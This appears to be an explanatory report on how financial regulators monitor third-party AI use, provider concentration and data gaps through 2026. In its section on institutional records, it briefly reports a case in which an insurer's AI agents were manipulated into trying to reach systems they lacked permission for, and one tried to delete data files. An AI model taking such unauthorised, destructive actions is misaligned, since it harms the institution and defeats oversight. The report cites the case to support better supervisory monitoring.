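Authorities mostly rely on institutions to rate their own services. An institution may prefer a low rating if a high one brings more scrutiny, and it may not know much about the service it is rating. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 24% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances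 and contracts.

The British regulators ask firms to rate materiality, which is similar but not identical to criticality. Their definition covers the size of the exposure, the number of customers, a model's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on solvency. An insurer might rate a model that helps set its reserves once a quarter as highly material, yet could probably manage without it for a week. A tool that verifies customers' identities might rate lower, even though its failure could lock thousands of people out of their accounts.

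With that limitation in mind, the two surveys give these figures:

| Share of AI uses reported by UK firms | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material | 16% | about 7% |
| Third-party share of the highly material uses | 35% | 53% |
| Both third-party and highly material (calculated) | about 5% | about 4% |

In 2024, firms rated 16% of their third-party uses as highly material. Third-party uses were 33% of the total, so about 5 in every 100 uses were both third-party and highly material (0.33 × 0.16 = 0.053). The same calculation for 2026 gives just under 4 in 100 (7% × 53%).

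Wraight reports that firms had more highly material AI systems in 2026 than in 2024. The percentage of systems that were highly material fell because firms had added many minor AI tools, so the fall does not show that the danger had shrunk. Third parties' share of the highly material systems also rose by half, from 35% to 53%. The number of highly material third-party systems must therefore have grown by more than half, although some of that growth came from having more firms in the survey.

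A count of uses, like a count of firms, does not account for size, so it is a poor measure of systemic risk. The 5 in 100 could be spread across small firms or include the main operations of every large one. The averages also reflect a few heavy users. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported in 2026, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer each.

### Concentration among providers

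The 2024 UK survey asked firms to name their top three providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most-named cloud providers received 73% of mentions, slightly less than in 2022. The top three model providers received 44%, up from 18%, and the top three data providers received 33%, up from 25%. The 2022 survey came out just before ChatGPT launched, so the jump for models probably reflects a new kind of supplier entering the market more than existing suppliers consolidating. In 2026, the top three cloud providers held 79% of what DIGIT calls "cloud and compute relationships", a slightly different measure.

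A company's share of mentions can understate how many firms use it. If every firm named the same three model companies, each company would receive only a third of the mentions even though every firm used it. The Cambridge figure of 76% for OpenAI is a share of institutions, so it can't be compared directly with a share of mentions. Neither measure accounts for how much a firm uses the provider, or for what.

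Market shares in separate layers also miss the links between them. A bank that pays for a chatbot may name the AI company but not the cloud company that runs it, because the bank has no contract with the cloud company. The FSB suggests that institutions ask suppliers about the suppliers' own key dependencies and that authorities combine the answers. No single bank can combine them, because it does not know what its competitors use. The FSB also suggests counting closely connected providers as one, such as a cloud company and a model company with the same owner.

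### Substitutability

The FSB points to providers' websites and public leaderboards, such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis, as sources on the relative cost and performance of AI services. This information is easy to obtain and up to date. An authority can use it to see that a comparable model exists, but not to determine whether a bank could switch to it. The bank would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, reconnect its software and retest the results before using them in work that involves customers' money.

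Switching time is more useful if the authority compares it with how long the operation can stop. If a bank needs six weeks to change models but can manage without one for only two days, the service is not substitutable in an outage, however many rivals the supplier has. It might still be substitutable if the supplier gave a year's notice before leaving the market. Estimates also need to allow for other customers, because when a large provider fails, many institutions may turn to the same two or three alternatives at once, and those companies may lack the spare computing capacity to serve them all.

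A supervisor could ask large banks to run a critical service on their backup model for a day, which would be better evidence than an estimate on a form. Banks should still limit how many backups they keep. The FSB warns that having too many providers can make an institution's infrastructure so complex that it is hard to manage.

### Systemic relevance in a five-bank example

The last step is to account for the size and role of the institutions. In a hypothetical country, five banks make up the whole financial sector, and four of them use third-party AI in critical operations.

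| Bank | Share of sector assets | Model in critical operations | Cloud the model runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | X | 1 |
| Second | 25% | Y | 1 |
| Third | 15% | Z | 2 |
| Fourth | 10% | none | none |
| Fifth | 10% | X | 1 |

Banks with 90% of the sector's assets (40 + 25 + 15 + 10) make critical use of third-party AI. Model X, the largest, supports banks with 50% (40 + 10). Cloud 1 supports banks with 75% (40 + 25 + 10), because models X and Y both run on it. An authority that looked only at models would see three competing suppliers and a largest exposure of 50%, and miss that a single cloud failure could disrupt three-quarters of the sector. Counting banks without weighting them by assets would also understate the exposure, since model X serves two of the five banks (40%) and cloud 1 serves three (60%).

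Now suppose that the first bank keeps model Y ready as a backup. If model X fails, only the fifth bank loses its critical service, so the exposure to X falls from 50% to 10%. But Y also runs on cloud 1, so the exposure to that cloud stays at 75%. If the first bank used model Z as its backup instead, it could also survive a failure of cloud 1, and the exposure to cloud 1 would fall to 35%.

Vertical integration could make the original position worse. If the company that owns cloud 1 also makes model Z, banks with 90% of assets depend on that company, three through its cloud and one through its model. A failure of cloud 1's data centres would not necessarily stop model Z, which runs on cloud 2, but the company's insolvency or a cyberattack on the whole group might.

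All these figures depend on the banks' own ratings. If the first bank rated its use of AI as not critical, the sector-wide figure would drop from 90% to 50% and the exposure to cloud 1 from 75% to 35%, even though the bank's technology had not changed. An authority with limited staff should therefore check the largest institutions' ratings first.

A bank's share of assets can also understate its importance. If the fifth bank processed payments for the other four, its failure would matter far more than its 10% share suggests. The FSB's other indicator for this step, the number of systemically important institutions with critical operations that rely on third-party AI, would reflect this if regulators had classed the fifth bank as systemically important.

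Britain has so far acted mainly on cloud providers. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, so regulators can oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. In the example, designating cloud 1 would bring the supplier behind the 75% exposure under this oversight, but not the maker of model X. The model could still fail while the cloud it runs on was working normally.

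## The gaps authorities reported and what has been done about them

Few authorities could yet carry out all five of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) steps for suppliers, and authorities know even less about the other vulnerabilities. The FSB sorted the obstacles its members reported into three groups: definitions, the cost and scope of monitoring, and the difficulty of judging which services are critical.

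### What the member survey found missing

Some authorities use the OECD's definition of AI or the EU AI Act's, which is based on it. Others have written their own, and a few have none. One country's adoption rate may therefore include an old statistical credit model that another's leaves out.

Firms within a country disagree too, especially about whether a model they bought and then modified is third-party. Suppose a bank built 40 of its 100 AI systems, bought 30 that it uses unchanged, and bought and modified the other 30. It could honestly report a third-party share of either 30% or 60%. An authority could avoid the problem by asking who trained the underlying model and, separately, whether the firm has changed it.

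Fewer than half of the 28 respondents (at most 13) collect data every year, and none collect it more often. Elsewhere, the FSB's report mentions "regular annual or biannual reporting" at some authorities. "Biannual" normally means twice a year, which would contradict the survey result. The FSB probably meant every two years, which would fit the British surveys of 2022, 2024 and 2026 and the Swiss surveys of 2022 and 2024.

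Between the last two British surveys, which were two years apart, third parties' share of highly material AI systems rose by half. Regulators cannot tell from the surveys whether the share rose steadily or jumped in the final months.

Many AI providers are outside financial supervision, so authorities lack information that only the providers have, such as how many banks use a particular version of a model and when the provider plans to withdraw it. Providers usually have no duty to give this information to financial supervisors, who would struggle to check it.

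The largest gap is in information on market correlations, which only a limited number of respondents collect. A few ask institutions to rank herding against other AI risks, which shows how worried institutions are about herding but gives little evidence of whether they trade alike. Some cover the subject in their work on supplier concentration, but the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that this could miss similar behaviour by models from different companies. The FSB had already pointed out how hard these risks are to monitor in its 2017 report, nearly eight years before the 2025 report.

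### Technology-neutral rules

The authorities the FSB interviewed said they preferred technology-neutral rules, which cover an activity regardless of the tools a firm uses. For example, a rule that lenders must explain why they rejected an applicant applies equally to a loan officer, a simple scorecard and a neural network. Such rules are consistent, and authorities don't have to rewrite them for each new technology. Firms also gain nothing by arguing that their software is not AI. The authorities planned to rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary, and were confident that they could still monitor AI.

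Technology-neutral rules can hide problems that AI makes worse. The FSB's examples are hard-to-explain models and pre-trained models whose makers disclose little about them. A lender that uses a scorecard can show which answers lowered an applicant's score, but one that uses a neural network may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the decision. A supervisor who checks only that applicants receive a reason would miss this difference.

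Supervisors with technology-neutral rules can still collect data specifically on AI. For example, a supervisor can apply the same outage rule to every computer system and ask on the reporting form whether AI was involved. Some authorities told the FSB that they were reviewing the need for AI-specific data collection built on their neutral frameworks. Adding such questions seems the better compromise, but it works only if firms agree on what counts as AI.

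### The proposed remedies

The proposals included shorter surveys, extra questions in existing regulatory returns, and data sharing between regulators of different sectors. They also included more comparable definitions and indicators, which international bodies could help develop.

Some of these remedies conflict. Adding questions to existing returns makes national monitoring cheaper, but returns differ between countries, so the results won't be comparable unless authorities agree on the wording. A shorter survey should get more responses, but the FSB doubts that surveys alone can establish which services are critical. Respondents also proposed combining surveys with interviews, which would help because an authority could send every institution a short form and then interview the heaviest users.

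Data sharing has fewer drawbacks where the law allows it. Suppose a bank supervisor, an insurance supervisor and a securities regulator each find that 20 of their firms depend on the same AI model provider. None of them may think 20 is many, but if they shared their data, they would see that the total is 60.

Most respondents planned to collect more data on AI, including through standardised reporting requirements. Their priorities were third-party relationships, algorithmic trading and how intensively institutions use AI. Some international work was also under way, including by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which was gathering data on AI in insurance and intended to publish its conclusions.

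### What the FSB asked of whom

The FSB suggested that national authorities work with domestic stakeholders to turn its indicators into formal metrics. It also suggested that they question institutions more closely about the vulnerabilities that are hardest to quantify, try AI tools in their own monitoring, and talk to AI companies. It encouraged them to share more data with other regulators in their country and to exchange information with authorities outside finance, such as competition authorities, which may already have studied the markets for chips and cloud computing.

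The FSB set separate tasks for itself and for standard-setting bodies, the international groups such as IOSCO that each write standards for one part of finance. It said they should help authorities share experience across borders, make definitions and indicators more consistent where feasible, and keep working on the remaining data gaps. This work includes finding ways to assess market correlations, model risk and misaligned systems, for which a national authority would have few existing methods to copy.

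The FSB's proposals are not compulsory. National authorities "should consider" improvements "as they see appropriate". The FSB set no deadlines, no common reporting template and no thresholds at which an indicator should cause concern.

### What followed in 2026

The FSB published its 2026 work programme in February. On 10 June it released a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for financial institutions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft was the FSB's first attempt to turn its assessments of AI into operational guidance. The consultation closed on 22 July. The FSB (2026) published responses from bank associations in several countries, insurers' groups and AI organisations, among others.

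The final version came out on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists its 12 practices, four on governance across the institution and eight on managing AI throughout its life. Three bear directly on monitoring:

- **AI risk management** includes documentation, assessments and records of where the institution uses AI.
- **Risk assessment** means judging the risks and significance of each application before deployment and for as long as it is in use.
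- **Third-party risk management** covers the performance and transparency of outside providers, concentration in the supply chain, and how the institution would carry on if a provider failed.

After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The practices are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

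The June draft also shows how little the data had changed in the eight months since the FSB asked for better monitoring. The FSB wrote that adoption "appears to have accelerated" since 2024, but it described adoption by banks, insurers and asset managers only in general terms, without comparable figures across countries. Its reference for the evidence from authorities' surveys leads to the British survey of 2024.

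IOSCO issued an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026, according to a footnote in the Global Financial Markets Association's response to the consultation (GFMA, 2026). The toolkit could lead securities regulators to ask similar questions, which would help make the answers comparable. But IOSCO covers only securities markets, so its toolkit cannot align the questions that bank and insurance supervisors ask.

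In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published on 31 August, FSB Chair Andrew Bailey warned about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and said that markets could still suffer a disorderly correction (FSB, 2026). The warning about frontier AI concerned cyber risk, Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The practices the FSB proposed in June were not designed for frontier AI, although some would help institutions respond to it, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

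In October Bailey set out the FSB's work on AI. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists AI, private credit and volatile government bond markets among the risks the FSB highlighted. The FSB has also said it will keep following developments and update the practices, so AI stays on its agenda after 2026. This promise to revise its advice to institutions is easier to keep than a promise to produce comparable data.

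Britain took two steps in October 2026. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, in which just over half of respondents answered the full questionnaire. If the rest answered a shorter form, the regulators were already using one of the remedies that FSB members had proposed. The FCA also published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, industry engagement and testing programmes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains that the guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI. This follows the technology-neutral approach. The guidance does not require firms to report anything.

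### How far the gaps have closed

None of the gaps that authorities reported in 2025 had closed by December 2026.

| Gap | Main development | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Differing definitions | The FSB consulted on a glossary for institutions | Narrowed slightly |
| Infrequent data | Britain repeated its survey after two years | Untouched |
| Providers outside supervision | Britain brought four cloud companies under oversight; the FSB advised institutions on third-party risk | Narrowed for cloud, much less for models |
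| Judging criticality | The FSB advised institutions to assess the significance of each AI application | Narrowed where institutions follow the advice |
| Market correlations | The Bank of England began work on simulating herding by AI agents | Untouched in data collection |

Definitions are the easiest of these gaps to fix because they require agreement rather than technology. The FSB asked respondents to the June consultation whether its glossary was clear and matched industry practice. If institutions adopt the final wording in their own records, authorities could later use the same terms in their surveys. Until they do, AI adoption rates will remain as hard to compare across countries as they were in 2025.

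In the June draft, the FSB repeated its earlier warning about market correlations, according to The Asian Banker. It also found little evidence at that point of generative AI trading fully autonomously, though institutions were exploring agents that could scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. If such agents become common before anyone collects data on them, authorities will have no earlier figures for comparison.

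### How institutions' records could become indicators

Good records inside institutions could supply many of the indicators that the FSB proposed in 2025. For example, a bank might keep an entry for the AI assistant that summarises its loan files. The entry would list the business line, the model and its version, its developer and cloud provider, the bank's rating of the tool's importance, the date of the last test, the backup, and whether an employee approves the output.

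A supervisor who received such entries from 200 banks could calculate the share of AI systems from third parties, the number of critical services that depend on each provider, and the number of banks using each model. The entries would also show how much the banks automate and which critical tools have no backup. The supervisor could repeat the calculation every quarter without writing a new questionnaire, because the banks would update the records for their own use.

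Institutions already have this kind of information. In one FSB case study, a large international bank uses an AI agent to spot new types of fraud and propose rules for catching them. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and human analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The bank's records show how much it depends on the agent and where people can still intervene.

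Records can also contain evidence about misaligned systems, for which the FSB could not name a specific indicator in 2025. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A supervisor would learn much more from the number of such results across insurers, together with the number of tests, than from the number of insurers that use agents.

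The FSB recommends that institutions keep this information, but following its practices does not oblige them to send it to authorities. Because institutions can adapt the practices, one bank may record each model version while another records only the name of the product. Smaller institutions may reasonably keep less information, which would leave the same gap in the data as not answering a survey. Outsiders cannot check the case studies or add them up because the institutions are not named.

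Even a careful inventory omits AI use the institution does not know about. The FSB warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without authorisation or for unapproved purposes. A bank could find some of it by checking its network traffic and staff expense claims.

An institution's records also cannot show a risk that arises from what other institutions do. A bank may know everything about its own trading model without knowing that ten competitors' models would sell the same bonds on the same day. An authority needs similar entries from every bank to look for such overlaps.

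Supervisors may ask for the records anyway. The law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervision and advised institutions to consider keeping a central AI inventory (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Supervision is probably the most realistic way to get usable data from voluntary advice. A supervisor that already examines a bank's models can ask to see its inventory, and after several examinations will know which entries are worth requesting from every bank.

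### Prescriptive rules and comparable reporting

The financial industry would rather keep expectations general. In its July response to the FSB, GFMA argued for technology-neutral principles and for relying on existing frameworks. There are good reasons for this. Banks already have rules for managing models and outside suppliers, and a second set for AI could make them document the same system twice. Detailed requirements also become outdated quickly. For example, a rule written for chatbots in 2023 would barely cover agents that can delete files.

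GFMA addressed its letter to Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the practices. Bowman sympathises with part of the industry's case. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and is working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking.

Comparable reporting would let authorities combine answers from different countries. If one country counts models, another applications and a third firms, nobody can tell how much of world banking depends on one model company. General principles do not solve this, because two banks can both follow a principle about managing suppliers and still keep records that do not match. A common form would also benefit international banks, which could prepare their answers once. The FSB already has a common format for incident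 reports, called FIRE.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Reporting which model it uses takes a bank staff time, but it doesn't restrict how the bank runs its business the way a rule about which model to use, or how to explain it, would. Authorities could reduce that work by asking for full details only about highly material systems. In the 2026 British survey, those made up about 7% of all the systems that firms reported, so a firm with 100 AI systems would, on average, describe seven in detail and only count the rest. The firm would still choose which seven, so the supervisor would need to check some of the other 93.
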